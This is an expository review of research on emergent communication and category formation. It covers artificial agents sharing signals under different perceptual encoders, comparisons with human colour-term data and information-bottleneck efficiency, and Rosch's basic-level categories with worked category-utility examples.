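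To check whether the match between bias and task mattered, the experimenters made one of the three attributes irrelevant to the game and gave each agent a bias for two of the three. In every version, the only stable type was the one biased towards the two relevant attributes. This is good evidence that communication can favour perception of what matters in the game. But the analysis doesn't show how a population would come to have that bias. Each pair also developed its own language, so newcomers never had to learn an established one.

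### Agreement without a shared reward

In *Multiagent Multimodal Categorization for Symbol Emergence*, Hagiwara, Furukawa and colleagues (2021) remove the shared reward of the referential game and treat agreement as a problem of statistical inference.

Their model assumes that each object has a hidden signal $w$. The signal makes some categories more likely for each agent, and each category makes some sensations more likely. An agent can therefore reason backwards from its sensations to a category and from the category to a signal. If agent A puts an object in category $c_A$ and agent B puts it in $c_B$, the probability of a signal given both categories is

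$$P(w \mid c_A, c_B) \propto P(w)\,P(c_A \mid w)\,P(c_B \mid w).$$

Anyone who wanted to use this formula directly would have to look inside both agents. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method for drawing samples from a distribution that is hard to sample directly, lets the agents divide the work:

1. Both agents observe the same object, and the sender infers a category from its own senses.
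2. The sender proposes a signal $w^*$, drawn with a probability proportional to $P(w^*)\,P(c_A \mid w^*)$.
3. The receiver compares $w^*$ with the signal $w$ that it currently uses for the object, and accepts the proposal with probability
$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{P(c_B \mid w^*)}{P(c_B \mid w)}\right).$$
4. The receiver updates its beliefs about which signals go with which categories. It then categorises the objects again, using both its senses and the signals.
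5. The agents swap roles.

For example, suppose the receiver has categorised an object as a cup, and it expects a cup 50% of the time with its current signal. If it expects a cup 20% of the time with the proposed signal, it accepts the proposal with probability 0.4. If it expects a cup 60% of the time with the proposed signal, it always accepts.

The acceptance rule works because the sender's beliefs cancel out. In general, the algorithm multiplies the ratio of the two signals' probabilities by the ratio of the chances of proposing them, in reverse order:

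$$\frac{P(w^*)P(c_A \mid w^*)P(c_B \mid w^*)}{P(w)P(c_A \mid w)P(c_B \mid w)} \times \frac{P(w)P(c_A \mid w)}{P(w^*)P(c_A \mid w^*)} = \frac{P(c_B \mid w^*)}{P(c_B \mid w)}.$$

The sender has already used its own beliefs to choose the proposal, so the receiver needs only its own beliefs to judge it. Over many rounds, the agents draw signals as if from a single model with access to both agents' data. They don't need a reward, but they need to know that they are observing the same object, whereas the receiver in a referential game has to work out which object the signal refers to.

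### Agents that lack some senses

Hagiwara and colleagues tested the method with data from a robot that had photographed, shaken and gripped 40 everyday objects. Agent A received data from sight, sound and touch, while agent B sometimes lacked one or two of these senses. The table shows how well B's categories matched the actual objects, as measured by the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is a perfect match and random grouping scores about 0.

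| B's senses | B rejects every signal | B uses the acceptance rule | B accepts every signal | One model with both agents' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight, sound and touch | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Sight only | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Sound only | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Touch only | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

With the acceptance rule, an agent with only one sense did about as well as a model that had direct access to both agents' data. Talking to a less capable partner did not make agent A's categories worse. In another run, A had sight and touch and B had only sound. Both improved, A from 0.73 to 0.82 and B from 0.41 to 0.71.

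Agents that accepted every proposal did worse than agents that ignored each other. Even A's score fell to 0.04 when its partner had only sight. Sharing signals therefore helped only when each agent could reject those that didn't fit its own experience.

These scores are for the same 400 observations that the agents had exchanged signals about. B may have improved partly because it had received A's signal for each object, so the scores don't show that B would sort new objects better on its own. The experimenters also set the number of categories and the number of signals to 40, the actual number of objects.

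After training with all three senses, B could also use a signal from A to predict what an unseen object looked like. In five of the six published examples, the picture closest to B's prediction showed the right object.

### Agents with different vision networks

Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, apply a similar rule to MSCOCO photographs. In their captioning game, each caption is a sequence of five symbols from a vocabulary of 100. The sender proposes one, and the receiver writes its own for the same photograph. The receiver calculates how probable its own visual features are given each caption, then accepts the sender's caption with a probability based on the ratio of these two values. It trains its language network on the caption it keeps. The language networks start with random weights, so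 they contain no human words.

One agent always used the base version of DINOv2 as its frozen encoder. Its partner used the same network, a smaller DINOv2, or MAE, which is trained to fill in hidden parts of images. The table gives averages over three runs. Its second column is the rank correlation between the two encoders' similarity scores. A shared signal is one that both agents gave to at least ten of the same 5,000 test pictures.

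| Partner's encoder | Similarity of encoders | Shared signals | Visual variation that the partner's signals predict | Success in finding the picture among ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same DINOv2 | 1.00 | 78 | 31% | 75.5% |
| Smaller DINOv2 | 0.42 | 47 | 29% | 62.0% |
| MAE | 0.07 | 11 | 12% | 35.5% |

With the smaller DINOv2, the agents shared fewer signals, but each was about as specific as before. The three signals that the experimenters matched across conditions covered mostly the same pictures as in the pair with identical encoders. Their boundaries differed slightly; for example, some food-like scenes moved from one signal to another. With MAE, few distinctions remained, and a typical shared signal covered about 21 kinds of object instead of nine.

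One explanation is that only categories that both encoders separate can become shared signals. Ochiai and colleagues consider this possible but say that three runs can't rule out that moderate differences sharpen the categories. The MAE agent's results give this explanation some support. Without communication, its signals predicted 34% of the variation in its own visual features, compared with 13% after it learned to communicate with the DINOv2 agent. The 34% figure varied greatly between runs, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

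The shared signals also followed the base DINOv2 agent's similarities more closely than the MAE agent's. When choosing the right signal for a picture from ten options, the DINOv2 agent succeeded 70% of the time with the MAE agent's signals, while the MAE agent succeeded 48% of the time with the DINOv2 agent's. But the MAE agent reached only 53% with its own signals, so part of this gap is probably due to its encoder being weaker at this task rather than the language being biased against it.

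The experimenters tested the acceptance rule with the smaller DINOv2 as the partner. Agents that accepted every caption averaged 3.5 different signals by the end, instead of 91, and found the right picture only 16% of the time. Agents that accepted captions at random, at the same rate as the normal rule, did no better than chance. Agents needed to check each proposal against perception, as in the experiment with missing senses. The rule only approximates Metropolis-Hastings here, partly because the networks' probability estimates are poor at the start of training.

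### Mixed encoders in a referential game

Differences in perception also cause trouble when agents share a reward. Garcia, Clouse and Butler (2022), in *Disentangling Categorization in Multi-agent Emergent Communication*, paired three types of encoder in a referential game: a standard vision network, one that describes a picture by its resemblance to parts of earlier pictures, and one that uses concept whitening to reserve a separate dimension for each known class.

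On photographs of ten bird species, pairs with the same type of encoder tended to do better, and mixing types reduced accuracy by up to 40%. With a concept-whitening receiver, the other two types of sender succeeded only 48% and 42% of the time. Mismatch may not be the main reason for these low scores, because two concept-whitening agents with a ten-symbol vocabulary reached only 53% in another run on the same birds. Using the encoder's ten concepts as one-symbol signals in that run gave 76%, so the agents had failed to make good use of categories they already had.

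On unfamiliar kinds of object, two agents with concept-whitening encoders reached 86%, compared with 77% for two standard agents. A standard sender with a parts-based receiver reached 75%, so a mixed pair can do nearly as well as two standard agents.

An encoder's accuracy at classifying pictures poorly predicts how well an agent will understand its partner. Parts-based receivers with 1,000 learned parts did worse than those with 10 or 100, although their encoders classified at least 91% of the birds correctly. A larger base network reduced this disadvantage. Garcia and colleagues also found that some mixed pairs had higher topographic similarity, but the pair with the highest score on unfamiliar objects (0.45) succeeded only 33% of the time.

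### Words that cut across perception

The agents in the experiments above could choose categories that suited their encoders. In *Lexical Consensus*, Vera (2026) instead taught agents words whose meanings the experimenter had chosen. The agents learned nonsense words from Lewis Carroll, such as "slithy" and "vorpal", for pictures that a frozen DINOv2 encoder had turned into lists of numbers. For each word, a learner received five examples and averaged them into a prototype. It then gave each new picture the word with the nearest prototype. With three words to choose from, guessing would be right 33% of the time.

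| Tier | What each word covers | Naming accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Native | One existing category | 94.3% |
| Near | Two categories that are close together in the encoder's space | 84.7% |
| Middle | Two categories a moderate distance apart | 65.4% |
| Far | Two categories that are far apart | 53.0% |

The 53% score on the last tier is still well above the 33% expected by chance, though Vera describes it as approaching chance. Prototypes do not seem to explain the decline, even though the average of two distant groups may lie in a region that belongs to neither. A learner that stored the individual examples did no better on the last tier (52.9%), and neither did a standard linear classifier (53.5%).

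The tiers were based on distances from the same encoder the learners used, so Vera ran a second test to separate appearance from meaning. It used 100 pairs of CIFAR-100 categories and measured how far apart their meanings were by distance in the WordNet hierarchy. Accuracy was about 88% for pairs that were close in the encoder's space and 82% for pairs that were far apart, whether or not their meanings were related. When encoder distance was controlled for, WordNet distance explained almost none of the remaining variation.

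This supports the claim that the encoder's geometry matters, but the effect is much smaller than in the four tiers. Vera attributes this to the narrower range of distances, though that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. According to the fitted relationship, the 32-point drop from near to far words would require a distance difference of about 1.5, but the close and distant pairs in the second test differed by only 0.2 on average.

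The competing words may explain much of the rest. If one word covers cats and trucks and another covers dogs and cars, the learner has to give different names to things that look alike. If one word covers both cats and dogs, the learner can confuse the two and still choose the right word. In the second test, each of the two competing words named a single category outside the pair's own groups, which would make such confusions less likely. A word that groups things that look different may therefore be hard to learn mainly because of what the competing words mean.

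Vera also had several agents learn the same words from different examples. Without feedback from each other, the word most of them chose was correct for 98.3% of new pictures, compared with 100% with feedback. Feedback hardly moved their prototypes closer together. There was little room for improvement because these words named single categories that a shared encoder already separated well. Measuring how much communication helps would require the agents to share harder words, such as those in the middle tier.

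With five examples, a frozen encoder makes some of these words much harder to learn and therefore to share, though it makes none of them impossible. Vera didn't test whether a trainable encoder would remove this limit. The results of Ohmer and colleagues give some reason to expect that a trainable encoder would at least weaken the limit, since their encoders moved towards whatever distinctions the language made.

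## Comparison with the colour terms of human languages

Agents' categories are easier to compare with people's for colours than for photographs. Researchers have measured how different two colours look to people, and speakers of more than a hundred languages have named the same set of colour samples. The comparison is hard for photographs because people label the same picture at several levels of generality, and there is no agreed measure of how alike two pictures are.

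### The World Color Survey

In 1969, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared the colour terms of 20 languages. They concluded that languages have at most eleven basic colour categories and tend to add them in a particular order, beginning with light and dark, then red, then green, yellow and blue. Critics objected that standardized colour samples separate colour from its everyday use.

*Modeling the emergence of universality in color naming patterns* (Baronchelli, Gong and colleagues, 2009) describes the World Color Survey, which Berlin, Kay and a colleague ran between 1976 and 1980. Interviewers asked about 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages to name 330 Munsell chips. The chips cover 40 hues in their most saturated form, plus ten shades from black to white.

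Each chip has coordinates in CIE L\*a\*b\* (CIELAB), the space that Steels and Belpaeme's agents used. Researchers can therefore treat a human language and a code used by agents as two ways of dividing the same 330 points. Speakers of a language often name the same chip differently, so researchers describe the language by the share of speakers who use each word for each chip.

### Complexity, informativeness and the optimal curve

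*Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) proposes that languages compress colours into words almost as well as possible. It applies the information bottleneck, a general method for compressing data while keeping the information that matters.

In their model, the sender is slightly unsure which colour it has in mind. Its meaning $m$ is a probability distribution centred on one chip, about as wide as the distance at which people can comfortably tell two colours apart. The sender chooses a word $w$ with probability $q(w \mid m)$, and the receiver works out how likely each colour $u$ is, given that word.

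The *complexity* of the vocabulary is the information that words carry about the sender's meanings, in bits:

$$I(M;W) = \sum_{m,w} p(m)\,q(w \mid m)\,\log_2\frac{q(w \mid m)}{q(w)}.$$

Its *informativeness* (also called accuracy) is $I(W;U)$, the information that words carry about the colour itself. An efficient vocabulary minimizes

$$F_\beta = I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;U),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much a bit of informativeness is worth. For each $\beta$ there is a lowest possible value of $F_\beta$, and the vocabularies that reach these values form a curve. No vocabulary of a given complexity can be more informative than the one on the curve.

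For example, suppose a world has two reds and two blues, all equally common. The sender never confuses red with blue but is only 75% sure which of the two similar shades it has in mind.

| Vocabulary | Complexity | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 |
| One word for the reds, one for the blues | 1 | 1 |
| Two words, each for one red and one blue | 1 | 0.19 |
| Four words | 2 | 1.19 |

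Four equally likely colours leave the receiver with two bits of uncertainty. A word for the reds reduces this to one bit, but a word that covers one red and one blue leaves 1.81 bits. Using four words instead of two doubles the complexity but adds little information, because the sender is unsure of the exact shade. Of these four vocabularies, a single word is best if $\beta$ is below 1, the red/blue division is best between 1 and about 5.3, and four words are best above that.

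To place a real language, Zaslavsky and colleagues find the $\beta$ at which its $F_\beta$ comes closest to the lowest possible value. They divide the remaining gap by $\beta$ to get the language's inefficiency, $\varepsilon$. For the vocabulary that mixes reds with blues, $\beta$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.81, which is how much less informative that vocabulary is than the red/blue division.

The 110 languages and American English had an average inefficiency of 0.18. Under an older theory that measures complexity by the number of common colour terms, the average was 0.70. The optimal vocabularies also resembled the real ones. On a scale where 0 means identical naming, languages differed from their optimal counterparts by an average of 0.18, compared with 0.47 under the older theory.

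The calculation also requires knowing how often people need to communicate each colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated this from the naming data. Because that could make the model appear to fit better than it does, they tested it on languages they had left out of the estimate.

### The category game

The first agent studies to use the survey predate this theory. Puglisi, Baronchelli and Loreto, in *Cultural route to the emergence of linguistic categories*, reduced colour to a single number between 0 and 1. Their *category game* is a referential game for a population of agents that start with no words and one category covering the whole interval:

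1. Two agents see two or more objects, all at least a distance $d_{\min}$ apart. The sender picks one as the target.
2. If the target shares a category with another object, the sender splits the category halfway between them. Both halves keep the old words, and each gets a new one.
3. The sender uses the word that last succeeded for the target's category. If no word has succeeded yet, it uses the newest.
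4. If the receiver picks the target, both agents delete every other word for that category. Otherwise the sender points to the target, and the receiver adds the word to its own category for that object.

The agents communicated successfully more than 80% of the time in all simulations and more than 90% in most, although their category boundaries typically matched only 60 to 70%. They could communicate despite this mismatch because neighbouring categories came to share names.

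Suppose the sender has a boundary at 0.50 and the receiver has it at 0.52, and both call the category above it "blue". The sender uses "blue" for a target at 0.51. The receiver puts this target in its lower category, which lacks that name, so the round fails and the receiver adds "blue" to that category. If the sender soon uses "blue" for another target between the two boundaries, the round succeeds and the receiver deletes the lower category's other names, so both its categories are now called "blue". When Puglisi and colleagues counted only boundaries between categories with different names, the match rose above 90%.

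Each agent has many private categories and a few shared, named ones. In the later study by Baronchelli and colleagues, agents had 20 named categories, give or take 10, even when they could have from 100 to 10,000 private ones. Puglisi and colleagues compare the small number of named categories to the ten or so basic colour terms of many languages.

*Cultural Evolution of Categorization* (2018), a review of such models, considers the small number a likely artifact, since agents can delete words but not private categories. The number also keeps falling if the simulation runs long enough, which Baronchelli and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. The small number is therefore weak evidence about why languages have so few colour terms.

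### Adding a feature of human vision

The smallest difference in wavelength that people can see, called the *just-noticeable difference*, varies across the spectrum. Baronchelli and colleagues tested whether this variation could explain why colour terms in unrelated languages resemble each other.

Each simulated group had 50 separate populations of 50 agents. In the "human" groups, $d_{\min}$ varied along the interval as the human just-noticeable difference does. In the "neutral" groups, it was 0.0143 everywhere, the human average. The measure of how much the populations in a group differed was the sum of the distances from the centre of every named category to the nearest centre in each other population.

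The neutral populations were 1.14 times as dispersed as the human ones. Kay and Regier had found the same ratio in the survey when they compared the real languages with versions whose categories they had randomly rotated around the colour space.

A small bias in perception can evidently make independent populations more alike without determining which categories any one of them forms. The exact match of 1.14 is less impressive, because the simulation used one dimension and the survey three, and the two ratios have different baselines. With other settings, the results agreed with the survey to within 10%, a margin not much smaller than the 14% effect. The measure also compares simulated populations only with each other, so they could all have clustered around hues that no human language treats as central.

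### Efficient networks with different boundaries

Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020), in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, trained pairs of neural networks in a reconstruction game. The sender saw one of the 330 chips and sent a word, and the receiver had to choose the chip from the word alone. The reward was

$$e^{-0.001\,d^2},$$

where $d$ is the CIELAB distance between the two chips. It is 0.90 for a miss of 10 units, 0.41 for 30 and 0.08 for 50.

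The agents had 50 words available but used far fewer. Kågebäck and colleagues varied how many they used by adding random noise to the colours the sender saw. The agents used fewer words when there was more noise.

For a given number of terms, the agents communicated about as efficiently as human languages do. But they often divided the colours differently, as the adjusted Rand index shows (1 is a perfect match):

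| Colour terms | Human languages with each other | Agents with human languages | Clustering with human languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 11 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The last column comes from an algorithm that groups chips by their similarity in CIELAB. It matched human languages better than the agents did at every vocabulary size, so the agents' resemblance to human languages is not evidence that communication made their categories more human-like.

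When the agents used few terms, they also failed to separate light from dark, a distinction that human languages make early. Kågebäck and colleagues suggest that the noise may be responsible, because it was equally strong in every dimension and the chips vary least in lightness. The agents did not add colour terms in the typical human order either.

### What a discrete channel contributes

In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) used a referential game with one distractor. The sender had 1,024 words, more than enough to name each colour chip separately. The researchers set a minimum distance between target and distractor to imitate communities that need finer or coarser distinctions.

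All 60 successful runs produced vocabularies close to the optimal curve. Their complexity ranged from 0.84 to 2.8 bits, similar to the human range, whereas a separate name for every chip would take about 8.4 bits. Finer distinctions led to somewhat more complex vocabularies.

When the distractor was at least the median distance between chips from the target, the best pair of agents won 98.8% of rounds using a vocabulary with a complexity of 2.68 bits. Among the vocabularies the experimenters built with a clustering algorithm, the simplest one that won every round had a complexity of 3.75 bits.

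Chaabouni and colleagues attribute this simplicity to the discrete channel, and they tested the idea by varying how discrete the messages were during training. After training, all agents had to use single symbols. Agents that learned by REINFORCE, with single symbols throughout, developed the simplest vocabularies. Agents that trained with smooth blends of symbols developed more complex ones, and the smoothest setting ($\tau = 10$) also clearly reduced efficiency.

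The trend within the smooth method is good evidence that discreteness has an effect. The comparison with REINFORCE is harder to interpret because the learning method changed as well. Discrete training also failed more often, and the analysis included only pairs that reached 95% success.

The game also favoured compact categories, unlike a game with purely random distractors. If a distractor is never within, say, 40 units of the target, a category less than 40 units across can never cause an error. The experimenters imposed no penalty for complexity, but their choice of distractors rewarded agents for grouping colours that look alike to people.

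### Efficient vocabularies that no language uses

To test how much it means that a vocabulary is close to the curve, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, generated 800 artificial vocabularies without agents. They placed three to ten prototypes on random chips and made each word more likely for colours closer to its prototype. They kept only vocabularies within the human range of complexity, 0.84 to 2.65 bits.

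These random vocabularies tended to be more efficient than the human ones, but 38% of the random vocabularies were clearly unlike any language in the survey. Near-optimal efficiency therefore does not show that agents have human categories, or that they needed communication to find them.

Efficiency does rule out some vocabularies. Carlsson and colleagues divided the chips into equal bands of hue, ignoring lightness. The resulting categories were highly convex and easy for a network to learn, but not especially efficient. Convexity alone therefore doesn't produce human-like colour terms either.

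### Passing a vocabulary to new learners

Carlsson and colleagues looked for a process that leads to vocabularies both efficient and human-like. Each generation in their simulation has one sender and one receiver:

1. The new sender learns from 300 examples of chips named by the previous sender. The new receiver then learns from the new sender.
2. Both agents play Kågebäck and colleagues' reconstruction game and adjust to each other.
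3. The sender names another 300 randomly drawn chips for the next generation.

Some chips are repeated, so a learner sees at most about 200 of the 330 on average and has to generalize to the rest. Vocabularies that are easy to complete from examples are more likely to survive.

After up to 250 generations, the vocabularies were about as efficient as the random ones but more similar to human languages. They stayed within the human range of complexity even when agents had 100 words available. The experimenters also started chains from the 302 random vocabularies that were least like human ones. On Zaslavsky and colleagues' scale, the average distance to the nearest human language fell from 0.38 to 0.25.

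Chains without communication drifted towards vocabularies that were too simple, and about 6% ended with one word for everything. Communication without new generations produced vocabularies more complex than any in the survey. This supports the view that learning favours simplicity while communication favours informativeness.

However, Chaabouni and colleagues' agents stayed near the human range without passing their vocabulary to new generations. This is probably because the games differed. The receiver in Chaabouni and colleagues' game had to reject one fairly distant colour, while the receiver in Carlsson and colleagues' game had to find the chip among all 330, so every finer distinction helped. Transmission is therefore not the only way to keep a vocabulary simple.

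Three-term vocabularies are a more specific test because the information bottleneck predicts a division for them that differs from those in the survey. Most of the three-term chains ended with something like the human division, and a smaller group ended near the theoretical optimum. The human division may be easier to reach. But 7% of the four-term chains ended with a combination of categories absent from the survey, so the process doesn't always lead to a human vocabulary.

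In *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025) train agents directly on success in the task, informativeness and complexity together. They distinguish success from informativeness with the example of a passenger who helps an inattentive driver go straight. If the passenger has only two words, "straight" and "veering" serve the task best, but words that each cover half the circle of steering angles give the driver more information about the angle.

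Tucker and colleagues report that limiting complexity makes agents' codes more like human languages. Training rewarded efficiency, so we would expect these codes to be efficient. Their resemblance to human languages is more informative, though Carlsson and colleagues obtained it without explicitly penalizing complexity.

### Large language models as learners

*Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2025) reports two colour experiments with large language models. In the first, the researchers asked 39 models to name the survey's chips in English. They gave each colour as red, green and blue values or, for models that accept images, as a coloured square. Many models did poorly. Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close to English speakers' naming, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 did not.

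The second experiment copied one that Xu and colleagues ran with people in 2013. In the original, each participant learned made-up colour words from examples, then named all 330 chips, and some of those answers became the next participant's examples. The vocabularies started out random and gradually came to resemble those in the survey.

Imel and Zaslavsky replaced the participants with language models. Each prompt gave numerical "features" and made-up labels, such as "Tovo", without mentioning colour. In a chain with 14 words, each prompt contained 84 examples.

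The vocabularies of all four models tested became more efficient and more human-like, mostly within about four generations. Only Gemini 2.0 covered the full human range of complexity. Gemma, Llama and Qwen ended up with simple vocabularies, perhaps because they were worse at learning from so many examples. Gemini's chains were more efficient than those of the human participants.

Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models are biased towards efficiency and aren't just imitating their training data. The made-up words rule out simple copying of English names, but a model may still recognize the numbers as colours, since web pages often list such values next to colour names. In the English test, all models performed poorly when the experimenters gave the same colours as CIELAB coordinates, which are much rarer in text.

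In another test, the stimuli were circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them. Gemini had difficulty when the circles were given as pairs of numbers, but developed compact categories when it saw pictures. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that online text does not link such numbers to perception. The test is further evidence that familiarity with colour codes may explain part of the main result.

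### Human vision in the colour space

The neural agents in the studies by Kågebäck, Chaabouni and Carlsson and their colleagues all received colours as CIELAB coordinates. The researchers also used CIELAB to set the rewards or choose the distractors, and to measure efficiency. CIELAB approximates human judgements of colour similarity, so much of the structure of human colour perception was built into these experiments from the start.

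Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient colour naming doesn't depend on biological constraints specific to humans. Their results support this for constraints such as the effort of speaking, which their agents lack, but not for vision. An experimenter could separate the effects of vision and communication by giving agents another animal's colour space and checking whether their categories still resemble ours. Agents without partners are also a useful comparison, because *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* reports that a vision network trained only to recognize objects can develop colour categories.

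Nedelcu, Lassiter and Smith (2024), in *Variability in communication contexts determines the convexity of semantic category systems*, argue that Chaabouni and colleagues' input strongly favours categories that follow its geometry. They gave agents a less direct representation of 400 objects with two features. One sender communicated with four receivers, and certain distant groups of objects never appeared together, so the sender could use the same word for these groups without confusing the receivers.

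These groups were the same for all four receivers in some runs and differed between receivers in others, and this affected how convex the categories became. A word that covers two distant groups works if no receiver has to distinguish them, but may fail with a receiver that does. Compact categories may therefore reflect the variety of situations in which agents communicate, as well as the space they start with.

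### Beyond colour

Harnad objected that colour is unrepresentative of categories in general, and the human data only partly answer this objection. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, reports that names for containers and animals, personal pronouns, and markers of number and tense are also close to the optimal trade-off. These findings extend the theory to other parts of human language, but don't show that agents would find the same categories there. According to Imel and Zaslavsky, colour is the only domain with both naming data from so many languages and experiments in which people pass on artificial vocabularies.

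Categories outside colour can also be efficient without resembling human ones. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) grouped language models' internal representations with k-means and found that the groups balanced compression and meaning better than human categories do. K-means minimises variation within groups, which probably accounts for some of this advantage. The study suggests that human categories look inefficient by this measure because people need them to be flexible.

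## Comparison with human basic-level categories

A kitchen chair in a photograph is also a chair and a piece of furniture. An agent's signal for the photograph could match any of these categories, so a comparison with human categories has to specify a level of generality. People nearly always call such a picture "chair". Psychologists call this middle level of the hierarchy the basic level. More general categories, such as furniture, are superordinate, and more specific ones, such as kitchen chair, are subordinate.

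### What sets the basic level apart

Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, argued that the basic level follows from how properties occur together in the world. Wings, for instance, occur with feathers more often than with fur. On this account, basic categories are the most general ones whose members still share many properties.

The evidence comes from 12 experiments, most of them with psychology students. In one, 200 students read the names of common objects and had 90 seconds per name to list the object's properties. A property counted if at least six of the 20 students given that name listed it. Judges then corrected the lists. In another experiment, students described the movements they would make when using an object. A movement counted if at least four students described it at the same point in the same activity. The table covers six hierarchies: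 musical instruments, fruit, tools, clothing, furniture and vehicles. The first two rows are averages over all six.

| | Superordinate | Basic | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties in common | 1.7 | 8.7 | 10.3 |
| Movements in common | 1.7 | 17.7 | 17.4 |
| Finding a masked object after hearing its name | 69% | 90% | 88% |
| Time to confirm that a name fits a picture | 591 ms | 535 ms | 659 ms |
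| Categories with an established sign in American Sign Language | 33% | 90% | 8% |

Pieces of furniture had no properties in common. Chairs had legs, a seat, a back and several other properties in common, and kitchen chairs had no additional ones. Moving from furniture to chair therefore adds most of the information.

In the masked-object test, students saw a card for a fifth of a second through a patterned screen and had to decide which side the object was on. Students who heard no name were right 81% of the time. Hearing "chair" improved on this accuracy, but hearing "furniture" did not. In the speed test, the false names always came from a different superordinate category, such as "apple" for a chair. Students could have rejected "apple" by recognising the chair only as furniture, but they still responded fastest to basic names.

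Rosch and colleagues also measured shape without relying on words. They traced the outlines of 64 objects, scaled them to the same size and calculated how much they overlapped. In 15 of 16 comparisons, objects from the same basic category overlapped more than objects that shared only a superordinate category. Other students then saw outlines averaged from two objects. When both objects came from the same basic category, such as two chairs, the students named that category correctly 78% of the time. When the objects came from different basic categories, such as a chair and a bed, students could identify the superordinate category only if they recognised one of the two objects.

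In the naming experiment, students wrote a name under each picture, and almost 99% of the names were basic. One group received all 54 pictures, including two kinds of chair and two kinds of apple, so only subordinate names could distinguish every picture. This group still used basic names 530 times out of 540. But nobody had to identify a picture from its written name, so the students had no reason to be more specific.

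Children showed the same preference for basic names. When 30 three-year-olds named nine pictures each, 269 of their 270 answers were basic names, though some were wrong, such as "blueberries" for grapes. Recordings of one girl's early speech contained almost only basic names for objects in these hierarchies. Children may simply copy the names adults use, so naming is weaker evidence of how they form categories than sorting, which depends less on names. When three-year-olds were asked which two of three pictures were the same kind of thing, they were right 99% of the time when the match was basic (two cats and a car) and 55% when it was superordinate (a cat, a dog and a car), compared with 33% expected from guessing.

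### Expertise and culture

Rosch and colleagues also tested trees, fish and birds, for which they had expected the basic level to be "maple", "trout" and "sparrow". The anthropologist Brent Berlin had found that the first plant names to develop in a language usually refer to groups of this kind, such as oaks and maples. For the students, however, the basic level was "tree", "fish" and "bird". Members of each of these categories had 10.7 properties in common on average, compared with only 12.2 for the more specific categories.

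Rosch and colleagues think this is most likely because their city-dwelling students knew too little about trees and fish. People who live among a few local species would notice bundles of properties that the students missed. One participant, a former aeroplane mechanic, listed many more properties of aeroplanes than the others did, and described different movements for different types of plane.

Tanaka and Taylor (1991) tested the effect of expertise by comparing experts' performance inside and outside their own field. Within their field, experts used subordinate names as often as basic ones and categorised objects equally quickly at both levels. The level people prefer therefore depends on what they know as well as on the objects.

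Atypical members of a category can have a basic level of their own. Rosch and colleagues suggest that people recognise a penguin as a penguin before they recognise it as a bird. They claim that the principle behind basic categories is universal, but not that every culture has the same ones. A fixed list of English nouns is therefore the wrong standard for the categories of artificial agents, which may have had very different experience.

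### Category utility

Rosch and colleagues explained the basic level by *cue validity*, which measures how reliably properties indicate a category. In *Explaining Basic Categories*, Corter and Gluck (1992) note that if cue validity is a probability, it can never favour the basic level over a more general one. Something with wings is at least as likely to be an animal as a bird, because every bird is an animal. Rosch and colleagues used a sum that isn't a probability, but gave no exact formula for it. The reverse measure, the probability that a member of a category has a given property, tends to favour the most specific categories. A robin, for example, is more likely to be able to fly than a bird in general.

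Corter and Gluck instead ask how much knowing the category helps someone guess an object's properties. Suppose that people guess a property as often as it occurs. If a property $f$ has probability $P(f)$, they guess it with that probability, and the chance that the object has it and they guess it is $P(f)^2$. Once they know that the object belongs to category $c$, this becomes $P(f \mid c)^2$. *Category utility* adds up the gains and weights them by how common the category is:

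$$CU(c) = P(c)\sum_f \left[P(f \mid c)^2 - P(f)^2\right].$$

For example, suppose a third of newspapers are tabloids, and 90% of tabloids have a picture on the cover, compared with 60% of all newspapers. Having a cover picture contributes $0.33 \times (0.81 - 0.36)$, or about 0.15. Black ink contributes nothing, because all newspapers use it.

A small example shows how a middle level of categories can be favored over the levels above and below it. The example has eight equally common items in two groups, with two kinds in each group and two items in each kind. Each group has one unique feature, each kind has three, and each item has one. An item also has the features of its kind and its group, for a total of five.

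The sum runs over every feature in this world, including those that no member of the category has. Each of the two group features has probability 1/2, each of the 12 kind features 1/4 and each of the eight item features 1/8, so their squares add up to

$$2 \cdot \tfrac14 + 12 \cdot \tfrac1{16} + 8 \cdot \tfrac1{64} = 1.375.$$

Within a group, one feature is certain, six occur half the time and four occur a quarter of the time. Their squares add up to $1 + 6/4 + 4/16 = 2.75$. The same calculation for the other levels gives:

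| Category | Share of all items | Sum of squares within it | Gain over 1.375 | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 1/2 | 2.75 | 1.375 | 0.69 |
| Kind | 1/4 | 4.5 | 3.125 | 0.78 |
| Item | 1/8 | 5 | 3.625 | 0.45 |

The name of a single item is the most informative but rarely useful, while the name of a group applies often but is not very informative. The name of a kind scores slightly higher overall than either. If each group had two unique features instead of one, the group name would score highest, at 0.94 compared with 0.91 for the kind name.

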